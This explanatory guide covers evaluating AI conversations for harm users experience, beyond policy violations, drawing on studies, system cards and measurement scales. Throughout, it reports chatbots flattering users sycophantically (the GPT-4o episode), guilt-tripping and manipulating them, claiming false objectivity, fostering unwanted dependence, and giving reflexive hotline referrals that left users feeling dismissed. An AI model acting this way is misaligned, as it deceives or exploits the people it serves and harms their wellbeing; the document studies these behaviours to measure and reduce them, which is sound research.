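# How to evaluate AI conversations for the harm people experience, not only for rule violations

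## What experienced harm is and what counting rule violations leaves out

Experienced harm is a bad effect of a conversation with an AI system, as the user feels or reports it, whether or not the system broke a rule. A person may leave a chat feeling manipulated, unsettled or misled even if nothing in the transcript is forbidden by the provider. Developers mostly test for rule violations, which are outputs that break the provider's written content policy. Violations and experienced harm often occur together. For example, a chatbot that encourages self-harm breaks a rule and will probably also distress the user. But either can occur alone, so counting violations doesn't measure how many people felt worse after a conversation.

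A ChatGPT update in April 2025 illustrates the difference between experienced harm and rule violations. OpenAI finished rolling out the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25 and began undoing it two days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that such exchanges can be "uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress", none of which is a category of forbidden content.

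The update had gone through a full review. It generally did well on offline evaluations, which run a model against fixed sets of test questions. The safety evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and their patterns of use. But some of the staff whose job was to talk to the model at length before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test than to these concerns, and later called that the wrong decision.

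The episode does not quite show that feelings are a better guide than metrics, because the thumbs-up ratings also reflected a kind of user feeling, and they were misleading. OpenAI had added them to the model's training as a reward signal, and its early assessment was that they had probably amplified the shift towards agreeable answers. Users sometimes approve of conversations that harm them. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no pre-launch test that tracked it. The failure was therefore partly the lack of a test for an existing rule and partly that nobody had asked users the right question. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives the number of people the update distressed.

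### How a rule-based evaluation works

A rule-based evaluation starts with a written policy. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a good recent example because its code of conduct for chatbots covers social behaviour that most policies leave out. The researchers wrote the code with help from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners. One rule forbids unsolicited praise, and another forbids a chatbot from presenting itself as a replacement for human company when the user is in distress.

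Next come the test prompts. Huang and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A small, cheap model first screened the opening messages for ones that had drawn a violation, and stronger models then screened what remained. That left 322 real messages, to which the researchers added 647 rewritten ones, for 969 in all. Each of 26 models answered each message once. An AI judge, which is a language model with instructions to label or score conversations, then checked every answer against the requirements that the message was liable to trigger. That made 3,147 checks per model, and the result is a fraction:

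violation rate = checks failed ÷ checks made

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for an August 2026 update, reports the inverse of a violation rate. Its main metric, "not_unsafe", is the share of outputs that OpenAI's policies do not disallow. On simulated conversations about emotional reliance, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961, so about 3.9% of its messages broke the policy.

A failure rate depends on what it is a fraction of. Grok-4.7, the best performer in *EUDAIMONIA*, failed 13.8% of its checks but failed at least one check on 32.2% of the messages. Neither figure measures prevalence, the share of users or conversations in which something occurs during a stated period. Test designers pick prompts because they are hard. OpenAI says it built its own test sets around cases its existing models were handling badly, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

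These evaluations give developers a definite target. When a model fails the rule on unsolicited praise, its developers know what to change and can check later whether they changed it. The Grok models went from failing 67.3% of the checks to 13.8% in 19 months. The results were also consistent across AI judges. When Huang and colleagues ranked the models using two other judges, the rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, was at least 0.96.

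Checking for rule violations also takes little compute. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes detectors for eight chatbot behaviours, including claiming to have emotions and promising unconditional agreement. A simple statistical classifier screens every reply and passes only the suspicious ones to an AI judge, which cut calls to the judge by 97.1% on a sample of ordinary WildChat conversations. A developer can run these detectors before release, without exposing any users to the model.

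### The vocabulary of measurement

Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister and spends an hour that night telling a chatbot about it. The chatbot agrees with each of her complaints, tells her she is unusually perceptive, and says that it, at least, understands her. None of its replies breaks the provider's policy, but the next morning she feels that the chatbot was manipulating her.

To measure how often this happens, an evaluator must first choose a construct, the thing that a measure should capture. Here it could be felt manipulation, the user's own sense that the AI tried to steer her unfairly. The evaluator can't get this directly from a transcript, as they could a word count.

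The evaluator can ask the user what she felt. Her answer is a first-person report, a user's statement about her own experience, like those Meta collected when it surveyed Instagram users about bad experiences. The evaluator can instead show the transcript to a stranger and ask whether the chatbot manipulated the user. The stranger's answer is a third-party rating, a judgement of a conversation by someone who was not in it. An evaluator who wants to know what the user felt but uses the stranger's label is using a proxy, a measure that stands in for the thing one wants to know. A thumbs-up would be a worse proxy, since she may well have pressed it at midnight.

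Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives consistent results. A measure is reliable if five strangers all give the transcript the same label, or if the woman gives the same answer on Tuesday as on Monday. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is meant to measure. A measure can easily be reliable without being valid. All five strangers may label the hour as warm support, but that label is still wrong as a measure of what she felt. Validity does depend on reliability to some extent, because a measure that gives a different answer each time cannot track anything closely.

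What people feel, what the chatbot did to them and what happened to them afterwards are different constructs, and a valid measure of one may be a poor measure of another. If the evaluator wants to know what the chatbot did, the woman's feeling is only a proxy, and a careful stranger with the transcript may be better able to judge than she is. To find out whether she and her sister stopped speaking, somebody will have to ask in a month. Participants in a workshop summarised in the Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* similarly urged separating harmful outcomes from the mechanisms that produce them and the circumstances of the user.

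Akpinar and colleagues are unusually careful to say that their study does not settle whether the behaviours they label harm anyone, which is a question of construct validity. To test the labels, they ran the AI judge three times on each question. It gave the same answer all three times in 86.8% of cases, which is evidence of reliability. Its labels agreed with one human annotator's 92.4% of the time, which is some evidence that it can find the behaviours in question.

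Even identifying rule violations can go wrong on unfamiliar material. When Akpinar and colleagues ran their AI judge on conversations from Replika, a companion app, it flagged 26.7% of the replies for claiming a physical body. Most of the flagged replies contained stage directions between asterisks, which role-players usually use to narrate actions. A user in a role-play may not take "sits down beside you" as a claim that the AI has a body, and the researchers leave open whether the judge was right.

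### Where a violation count falls short

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticises how developers test for interaction harms, which are gradual changes in a person's behaviour, beliefs or relationships that develop through repeated use. It argues that current evaluations are static, assume one universal user, and have limited construct validity. It is a position paper with no measurements of its own, so the evidence for each fault has to come from elsewhere.

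They call an evaluation static when it scores fixed inputs and outputs in isolation. In their example, a student talks to a companion chatbot every day for months. Each reply passes, but the student slowly grows more dependent on the chatbot. The same problem appears within one evening in the case of the woman with the sister, since agreeing with a complaint is ordinary kindness, but not thirty times in a row.

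A violation rate doesn't show how violations are distributed across conversations, which affects what users experience. In 1,000 conversations of 20 replies each, a violation rate of 1% per reply means 200 bad replies. There could be one in each of 200 conversations, or they could make up every reply in ten conversations. Violations seem to cluster in real conversations, at least among troubled users. Akpinar and colleagues ran their detectors on 705 conversations from people whose chats showed signs of delusion. After a reply in which the chatbot appealed to its own need for the user's company, the next reply did the same about seven times as often as the overall rate would predict.

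Developers have partly answered this objection since Ibrahim and colleagues raised it. OpenAI's August 2026 tests on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance use simulated users who respond to what the model writes, and the company scores every reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger typically isn't apparent from any single message. These are improvements, but OpenAI is still counting policy violations, and simulated users can't show how a conversation affects a person afterward. Ibrahim and colleagues would accept simulation as interactive testing only if someone had validated its results on real people.

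OpenAI's results suggest why that condition matters. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on the simulated self-harm conversations, a statistically significant drop from the 0.967 scored by the model it replaced. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the new model on live traffic. Either the simulated users were unlike real ones or the live monitoring missed something, and OpenAI said it would investigate.

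The second fault is that the grader imagines an average user, because test prompts usually don't describe the person asking. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters. It put questions about health and money to three leading models and had an AI judge rate the safety of each answer twice on a scale from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with a specific profile. Professionals in healthcare and finance wrote the profiles, which described clients of low, medium or high vulnerability. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user, but the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. For users of low vulnerability they scored 5 to 6, so the generic rating was, if anything, a bit harsh for them.

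Kempermann and colleagues found that mentioning users' circumstances in the prompt did not fully close the gap. They added up to five facts to each prompt, and the result held whether these were the facts users said they would be most likely to disclose or those professionals considered most relevant to safety.

The direction of this result is easier to trust than its size. The researchers did not formally check the AI judge against human experts, and the judge may give an answer a lower score simply because it has been told about the client's debts and isolation. The score is also a third party's rating of written advice, since no actual debtor followed the advice or said how it felt to receive it. Still, the result matters for any evaluation that reports a single score for everybody. OpenAI acknowledged a related problem in its first statement on the GPT-4o update, which said that one default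 personality could not suit all of the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

The third and most fundamental fault is limited construct validity. A classifier can establish that a reply contains manipulative language but, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, not that the language influenced anyone's decision. Classifying the text is enough for illegal content, because the harm lies in the text. The harm of manipulation or dependence lies in an effect on a person, so a measure based only on text has to be validated by a separate study of people.

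Content policies mainly list things a model must not say, but much of what troubles people is how the model says things that are allowed. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports that companion chatbots' harmful replies were seldom hostile. They were most often caring and curious, and they mirrored the user's feelings so closely that they made harmful beliefs and behaviour seem normal. The study used invented personas as its users, and its only labels were harmful and not harmful. But the pattern fits the GPT-4o episode, in which some of OpenAI's expert testers worried about the model's tone and style but did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

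In response, OpenAI added more tests. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced test sets for emotional reliance and mental health, and by GPT-5.1 OpenAI had made both part of its baseline safety review before release. Both use the not_unsafe metric. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi objected that such scores only show whether the model violated the policy, while he most wants to know whether the response helps or harms the user. That seems to describe the metric correctly. The scores could still be useful, since a model that breaks the policy on emotional reliance less often may well leave fewer people dependent on it, but confirming this would require measuring dependence in the people who use it.

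### Why rules remain necessary

These points don't justify replacing the policy with a questionnaire, partly because the same reply can seem manipulative to one user and kind to another. A developer who tried to eliminate every report of discomfort would end up with a chatbot that never disagreed with anyone, which is roughly how the GPT-4o update went wrong.

Feelings can also be mistaken. If the chatbot had told the woman that she owed her sister an apology, she might have mistaken unwelcome honesty for manipulation. Pleasant feelings can mislead too. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* warns against treating satisfaction as efficacy, because a person can greatly enjoy talking to a therapy bot without any reduction in symptoms, and can get real help from one that is clumsy to use. Some outputs, such as instructions for an attack, are wrong however the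 user feels about them.

Enforcement is also a problem, because a provider cannot block a reply for unsettling someone when it learns of the feeling only afterwards, if at all. Akpinar and colleagues argue for measuring risk for this reason. Psychological harm depends on the user's circumstances and builds up over time, and the records a running product collects lack the information needed to detect it. Those records do include the model's behaviour, which the developer can change. Akpinar and colleagues also state that a detection is not evidence that any particular user was harmed, and that nobody should use one to judge an individual.

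Rules can also cover more than they usually do. Huang and colleagues' code would catch at least the unsolicited praise in the woman's conversation, and perhaps also the chatbot's remark that it, at least, understood her. If a policy omits such behaviour, its writers can add it once they have some reason to believe that it matters to the people who experience it.

Evidence that a model behaviour harms people has to come from studying those people. Ibrahim and colleagues describe first running experiments with human participants to establish which model behaviours change what people feel, believe or do, and then building quick automated tests for the confirmed behaviours. Most existing rule sets were written without such experiments. Akpinar and colleagues chose their eight behaviours because each had a plausible route to harm, could be defined narrowly and could be detected in a single reply.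 They say the most important remaining work is to link these detections to independent evidence of how users fared.

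## Deciding which experiences to measure

A user who says a conversation "felt wrong" could mean a lie, a snub or a creepy turn of phrase, and each needs a different fix. Very broad categories don't help much either. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) sorted 18 months of Reddit posts about AI harms, and "user frustration" was by far the most common label, applied to 45% of the posts. Posts could carry several labels, and people who describe another harm are often frustrated too, so the label fits almost any complaint.

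A more useful list comes from collecting many accounts of bad experiences, grouping similar ones and defining each group. Several teams have done this, and their results depended heavily on where they collected the accounts.

### Where the existing lists come from

For *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2025) surveyed 283 adults in 2024, nearly all recruited through a paid product-testing site. Participants had to live in the United States, have lived experience of mental health problems, and say that an AI chatbot had affected them badly. They described what the AI did, how it affected them and what their circumstances were. Two researchers drafted categories from about a quarter of the answers, four refined them, and the whole team agreed on the final list. Seven people with lived experience of mental health problems then checked the list in workshops.

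The resulting taxonomy has 19 AI behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 user contexts. The behaviours include refusing to help, flattering the user and being relentlessly positive. The impacts include feeling unsupported, over-reliance, regret and loss of agency. The contexts include the user's mental health, income and reason for turning to the AI.

Behaviours and impacts don't correspond one to one, as the researchers showed with stories they composed from the survey answers. In one story, a woman fighting alcohol cravings asks for help and gets only a referral to a hotline. In another, a man with schizophrenia asks about noises he hears, and the AI insists that he is probably overthinking. Both feel that the AI does not see them as individuals, but counting refusals would identify only the first case.

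The survey can't show how common these experiences are, because only people with a bad experience to report could take part. In 51% of the 290 accounts analysed, the experience interfered with daily activities. But that is a share of the bad experiences remembered by people with a history of mental health problems, most of them under 36. The survey also misses people who didn't realise a chatbot had harmed them.

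Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It*, worked from conversations instead of memories. They extracted 35,390 conversation excerpts from screenshots that 10,149 users had posted on Replika's Reddit forum over six years. Their first codebook concentrated on bad outcomes, such as financial loss, and overlooked problems particular to relationships, such as manipulation and infidelity, so they rebuilt it around what the chatbot did. Two people coded 2,000 excerpts, and GPT-4o labelled the rest. Its agreement with the human coders was acceptable, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

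This produced 10,314 harmful instances in six categories:

| Category | Share of harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% |

Relational transgression, the category that content policies are least likely to cover, includes disregarding the user's feelings, controlling or manipulating the user, and "cheating" with someone else. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish four roles the AI can play, depending on who starts the harmful behaviour and how directly the AI takes part. A perpetrator starts the behaviour and carries it out, while an instigator nudges the user into it. A facilitator actively helps with something the user started, and an enabler only encourages it.

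Users chose which screenshots to post, and they probably favoured shocking or funny ones. Some users were trying to provoke the chatbot, and one popular challenge was to hand Replika a virtual gun and see what it did. Screenshots also capture a single startling reply better than gradual pressure, which may be partly why manipulation made up only 3.5% of the instances. The posts end in March 2023, so the replies came from much weaker models than today's.

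In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts about AI from two Reddit forums. With help from language models, they assigned each post one main theme, and they grouped the 14 themes into five dimensions. The largest, with 38.6% of posts, was self-regulation difficulties, which covers addiction, relapse and attempts to cope. The others concern autonomy, making sense of AI, social influence, and technical risk and recovery.

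The forums were r/ChatbotAddiction and r/AIDangers, so it is not surprising that addiction was a common theme. Many of the other posts are about extinction or lost jobs and have nothing to do with a conversation. The published theme counts add up to only 1,185, so the percentages seem to describe about half of the collection. The study adds people's accounts of trying to stop, which a screenshot can't show. One user had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot.

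Researchers can also start from published reports. *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users* (Markham, Remfry and colleagues) identifies 11 groups of harms in academic and press sources from 2024 and 2025. Such a review is good for identifying kinds of harm, but journalists tend to write about the worst cases.

### Six experiences to ask about

None of these lists is ready to use in an evaluation. Chandra and colleagues' 21 impacts include feelings, changes in behaviour such as social withdrawal, and physical harm. Of these, a user could report only the feelings right after a conversation. The 21 impacts also don't include feeling manipulated. Manipulation appears in their taxonomy as something the AI does, and the closest impact is loss of agency.

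The six constructs below leave out the outcomes and merge feelings that overlap. They reflect a judgement about what most evaluations need, and other choices are possible. Some of the examples come from *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes seven ways chatbots exploit people's urge to build and look after relationships. None of the exchanges would break a typical content policy, though a few might break Huang and colleagues' stricter code of social conduct.

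| Construct | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Felt manipulation | The user's sense that the AI tried to steer them unfairly | In the middle of a cheerful chat, a companion suddenly says "Don't abandon me" (Hiniker and colleagues) |
| Unease | A sense that something about the exchange was off, whether or not the user can say what | ChatGPT talks so much like a friend that the user feels uneasy afterwards (Chandra and colleagues) |
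| Feeling misled | The user's sense that the AI gave them a false or one-sided picture, including of itself | A user asks Gemini whether it has been complimenting her, and it says it is being "totally objective" (Hiniker and colleagues) |
| Feeling dismissed | The user's sense that the AI did not take their feelings or needs seriously | A user says his daughter was bullied, and Replika remarks that it's Monday (Zhang and colleagues) |
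| Unwanted dependence | The user's sense that they rely on the AI more than they want to and struggle to cut down | A companion ends every evening by telling the user to come back whenever she can |
| Later regret | The user's wish, looking back, that they had not had the conversation or acted on it | A user says she gives up easily, and her AI boyfriend calls this taking responsibility for herself (Hiniker and colleagues) |

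Feeling manipulated involves believing that the AI was after something and went about it unfairly. The user whose companion said "Don't abandon me" found such lines forced, but also felt bad about deleting them and asking for a new reply. Unease doesn't require that belief, since someone can find a friendly conversation unsettling without thinking that the chatbot lied or had a purpose.

A user feels misled once they can point to a false impression. They can feel misled without feeling manipulated, since a chatbot may just get a fact wrong. If an evaluator treats the two feelings as one, ordinary factual errors will look like attempts at influence.

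People can feel dismissed by even an accurate or cautious reply, because the feeling depends on how they are treated. One participant in Chandra and colleagues' survey asked an AI for help with alcohol abuse, and it directed them to a suicide hotline. A safety evaluation might well have passed that reply, but the participant felt alienated, and foolish for having asked.

Dismissal can happen in a single message and tends to drive people away, whereas dependence builds up over many conversations and draws them back. Dependence counts here only if it is unwanted, since some people are content to talk to a chatbot for hours a day. An evaluator may still worry that these people are losing friends, but that is an outcome to measure separately because they don't feel it as harm.

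Regret is a judgement about the past, and a single conversation can cause it. The woman with the AI boyfriend told the researchers that backing down now seemed to her "a really smart thing to do". She would report no harm today but might regret the advice in a year. Chandra and colleagues define regret more narrowly, as guilt, regret or helplessness when the AI fails to give support or empathy. Their definition would not cover her, because the AI gave her warm support.

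The constructs overlap, so a user should be able to report several at once. Zhu and colleagues gave each post a single theme, which hides such combinations. The short list also leaves out some experiences. A participant in Chandra and colleagues' study asked ChatGPT about their heritage and felt that it was biased against their background. None of the six constructs captures that well, so an evaluator who expects such conversations should add one for feeling discriminated against.

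### Feeling wronged and being wronged

A user can feel bad without having been wronged by the chatbot, or be wronged without feeling bad. The table below shows the four possible cases, using the earlier example of the woman talking to a chatbot about the quarrel with her sister. The chatbot "wrongs" her if it treats her in an objectionable way, even if nothing bad comes of it. Manipulating her is a process harm of this kind. If she ends up worse off because of it, that is an outcome harm.

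| | The chatbot wronged her | The chatbot did not wrong her |
|---|---|---|
| **She feels wronged** | It says it will be lonely if she leaves to phone her sister, and she resents the guilt trip | It tells her, correctly, that she was unfair to her sister, and she feels attacked |
| **She does not feel wronged** | It flatters her into ignoring her sister's calls, and she finds the conversation comforting | It helps her write an apology, and she thinks no more about it |

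A survey of users can count only the harm they noticed. Chandra and colleagues' participants, for example, had all noticed something bad. Zhang and colleagues captured some of the harm users didn't notice by separating actual from potential harm. They called a harm actual if the user reported it or showed distress, and potential if nobody complained but the chatbot's behaviour, such as encouraging drug use, could do damage.

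An evaluator can also ask people close to the user. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which covers 185 reports, used a survey with a separate form for parents, siblings, partners and others. The form asked how the user's behaviour or emotions had changed and whether the user had become isolated. They may see changes that the user can't, but they may also blame the chatbot for changes it didn't cause.

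The number of cases in the bottom-left cell depends partly on what counts as manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is at its core hidden influence. The target is unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it, and if the target does notice, the manipulation was only attempted. If they are right, people cannot recognise successful manipulation while it is happening to them. Reports of felt manipulation would mostly count failed attempts, and a chatbot that became better at manipulating people would seem to be improving because fewer people would report it. Some users would work it out afterwards, which is one reason to ask them again later. Experimenters have used chatbots to steer people who did not notice.

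But a lot of everyday manipulation is not hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the examples of guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, all of which are hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that in these cases the manipulator hides the intention instead of the influence. That doesn't seem to work for a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, since the teenager's intention is obvious.

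The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, adds the case of a woman who works in online marketing and starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

Klenk also argues, without relying on intuitions about cases, that whether an act is manipulative should depend on the manipulator and not on how alert the target is. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation has to be hidden, the salesman did not manipulate the buyer, although he behaved just as he would have with a less alert customer. One could answer that manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence, but Susser and colleagues reject that definition, and it still wouldn't cover open guilt trips.

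Robert Noggle offered a different account of manipulation in 1996. He argued that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, for example by making them believe something false or feel an emotion out of proportion to the situation. A guilt trip counts because the guilt is excessive, even if the target sees what is going on. The account fits nagging less well, since nagging need not trick anyone. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle accepts that some manipulation works by trickery and some by pressure, and proposes a single account of both.

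Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons they have for doing so. Klenk later renamed this carelessness "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" suggested that manipulators were lazy. A company that tunes a chatbot to keep people talking, and doesn't care whether its replies give them a reason to stay, seems to fit the definition even if every user knows about it. But the definition is broad enough to also cover parents who get small children to do things without explaining why, which Klenk suspects is often permissible. An evaluator who adopts it still has to judge whether a manipulative reply was wrong before putting it in the left-hand column.

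Whichever account is right, some manipulation is hidden, so a survey of users can't count all of it. If Susser and colleagues are right, a user who reports recognising manipulation at the time has noticed a failed attempt. If Noggle or Klenk is right, the chatbot may still have manipulated that user, and the report is direct evidence of the problem.

Manipulation doesn't necessarily mean that users have lost control of their choices. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation undermines autonomy, but Klenk and Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. They conclude that researchers have to test for a loss of autonomy rather than infer it from manipulation.

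The top-right cell holds discomfort that involves no wrong, such as hearing bad news or honest disagreement. Users' reports often don't show whether a case belongs there. One participant in Chandra and colleagues' survey felt ashamed as a parent after an AI made them question their past choices. The AI may have been cruel or right. Another participant, who was struggling with anxiety, asked about their medication. The AI recommended seeing a doctor instead of answering, which made the anxiety worse, though the recommendation may still have been sensible.

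Strong emotion alone doesn't show that a chatbot wronged someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that graphic warnings about smoking aren't obviously manipulative, and that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulation if what they prefer to do is seriously immoral. A better test, suggested by Noggle's early account, is whether the feeling fits the facts. If the woman did treat her sister badly, some guilt is appropriate, and the chatbot did not wrong her by prompting it. The chatbot wronged her if it exaggerated what she had done or made her feel guilty to keep her talking. The manner also matters, because a chatbot can deliver accurate bad news with contempt.

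An evaluator should keep reports of legitimate discomfort, because they are reports of experienced harm and may point to something the chatbot could have said more kindly. The evaluator should record separately how bad the user felt and whether the user thought the treatment was fair. Finding out whether it was actually fair requires checking what the chatbot said against the facts of the case, some of which will not be in the transcript.

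## Choosing and writing the questions

An evaluator who has chosen a construct must turn it into questions that users can answer. Psychologists usually write several questions for each construct, because a single answer can depend too much on one misread word. Each question or statement is called an item, and a set of items that add up to one score is called a scale. On most scales, people read a list of statements and mark how strongly they agree with each.

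Using a scale that someone has already tested can save months of work and lets the evaluator compare results with other studies, but the scale has to suit what people are rating. In *Applying the Perceived Creepiness of Technology Scale to Social Robots*, Turner, Bowen and colleagues tested a creepiness scale on six robots, although its developers had worked largely with wearable gadgets. One item was about feeling uneasy "wearing this system in public", which doesn't apply to a robot waiter, and each of the five raters interpreted it a little differently. Four of them also ranked the robots quite differently when simply asked which were creepiest. The trial was tiny and the raters were the researchers themselves, but the problem with the item is clear from its wording.

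If no existing scale fits, the evaluator can reword one or write a new one. Either one needs its own testing, because a scale that works for advertisements may not work for chatbots.

### Scales for manipulation, deception and unease

Marketing researchers have had a scale for something like felt manipulation since 1995, when Margaret Campbell published six items on "inferences of manipulative intent". She meant a consumer's inference that an advertiser is trying to persuade by "inappropriate, unfair, or manipulative means". One item reads "The way this ad tries to persuade people seems acceptable to me." Other researchers later replaced "ad" with "atmosphere" to study shops.

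In *Multidimensional Perception of Manipulation Scale Validation and Its Impact on Satisfaction*, Berthiaume, Rajaobelina and Ricard (2024) object that Campbell's items mostly record whether people find the persuasion acceptable, and that the only emotion the items cover is irritation. Their scale for shoppers also covers what people felt and what they did as a result, such as buying things they didn't need.

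Campbell's items need more changes than swapping in "chatbot". People know that an advertisement is trying to persuade them, but many users don't think of a chatbot as persuading them of anything. Someone who read "the way this chatbot tries to persuade people" might wonder what it referred to, or start to suspect the chatbot because of the question.

Van Nimwegen, Bergman and Akdag (2022), in *Shedding light on assessing Dark Patterns*, wrote 25 candidate items about dark patterns, which are interface designs that trick people into doing things they didn't intend. They tried the items on two web stores they had built, one honest and one full of tricks. The item "I felt deceived/misled by the system" would suit a chatbot, as would one about the system using the person's emotions to trick them. Others, such as one on spending more money than planned, would rarely apply. The researchers also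 cite an earlier experiment in which 55% of participants failed to spot malicious designs in apps, so even a good scale of this kind will miss deception that people have got used to.

The best-known tool for measuring unease is the Perceived Creepiness of Technology Scale, which Woźniak, Karolus and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Creepy Technology*. It has three parts: implied malice ("The design of this system is unethical"), undesirability ("The system looks bizarre to me") and unpredictability ("I don't know what the purpose of the system is"). The researchers designed it for first impressions of a device, but a typed conversation has almost no visual appearance, and a user may become uneasy only after an hour.

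In *Creepy Assistant*, Phinnemore, Reza and colleagues (2023) made a similar scale for voice assistants. Its items cover control, data collection, social norms and deception ("This voice assistant behaves in deceptive ways"). Voice assistants are closer to chatbots, but the people who tested the scale read descriptions or watched videos of someone else using one, so nobody knows whether the items work as well for people rating their own conversations.

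*Introducing and Testing the Creepiness of Situation Scale (CRoSS)* (Langer and König, 2018) may be the most promising starting point, because people use its scale to rate a situation instead of a device. It defines a creepy situation as one that causes uneasy feelings and is ambiguous, for example about how to behave, which describes an unsettling conversation rather well. Langer and König developed the scale with 882 American and German participants, but in three of the four studies these participants too were watching a video.

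### Scales for dependence and bonding

Researchers have worked with chatbot users to develop several scales for dependence. *LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) measures two kinds. Six items cover instrumental dependency, which means relying on a language model to think and decide ("Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions"). Another six cover relationship dependency, which means treating the model as company ("I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion"). An evaluator should report the two scores separately, since a consultant who asks a chatbot about every decision may never have told it anything personal.

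*Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence* (Wei, Chueng and Liu, 2026) describes a five-item scale that leaves out task use and time spent. The scale is short enough to add to almost any survey, and its sample is by far the largest. But the conference abstract doesn't list the items or compare the scores with anything outside the scale.

*Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory. It has four parts: emotional realism ("I believe the AI genuinely cares about me"), separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. The researchers meant it to be neutral about whether such bonds are good or bad. Among users with an emotional relationship to an AI, those with higher scores agreed more strongly that the AI made their lives more meaningful and hopeful (a correlation of 0.53, where 0 is no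 association and 1 is a perfect one). A high score alone is therefore not a sign of harm.

| Scale | Items | Main survey samples | What people rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berthiaume and colleagues' manipulation scale | 13 | 225 consumers | Shopping experiences |
| Perceived Creepiness of Technology Scale | 8 | 209 to build it, 100 to test it | Pictures and videos of devices |
| Perceived Creepy Assistant Scale (Phinnemore and colleagues) | 7 | 198 to build it, then two tests of 100 | Descriptions and videos of voice assistants |
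| LLM-D12 | 12 | 526 people in the UK | The language model they used most |
| AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence scale | 5 | 5,855 participants | Their dependence on chatbots |
| Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory | 20 | 673 users in China | Their relationship with an AI |

These scales leave large gaps for someone evaluating conversations. The scales for manipulation, deception and unease were made for other things, and none of the scales covers later regret or the feeling of being dismissed. Dependence is only partly covered, because neither LLM-D12 nor the bonding inventory has an item on whether users want to rely on the AI less. Researchers are publishing new scales quickly, so it is worth searching again before writing one.

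### How researchers validate a scale

Chen and colleagues followed the usual steps and described them fully. They first interviewed 52 people who used AI for emotional support, friendship or romance, then sorted 477 passages from the interviews into 48 themes and then six dimensions. Interviews reveal experiences that a researcher might not think to ask about. For example, some users had tried to comfort the AI when it seemed upset, and two of the final items cover this.

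The team wrote 51 candidate items based on the interviews, keeping the participants' own language where possible. Three experts rated each item for relevance and clarity, and the team dropped two items. One expert pointed out that an item about whether the AI "genuinely cares" could refer to its sincerity or to the relationship.

The 673 users then answered the remaining 49 items. The researchers used exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together and assumes that a common factor lies behind each group. An item's loading shows how closely it follows a factor. The researchers removed items with a loading below 0.40 and items that followed two factors at once. This left twenty items in four groups instead of the six that the interviews had suggested. Believing that the AI has a mind and believing that the relationship is real had been separate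 themes in the interviews, but they fell into the same group in the survey.

Some patterns in any set of answers are accidental, so researchers need to check the grouping on other people. Chen and colleagues had randomly split the 474 users who saw the AI as more than a tool or assistant into two halves and explored only one. They ran a confirmatory factor analysis on the other half, which tests how well a grouping fixed in advance reproduces the correlations between items. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and 0.90 is the usual minimum, the four groups scored 0.919, compared with 0.827 for a single group.

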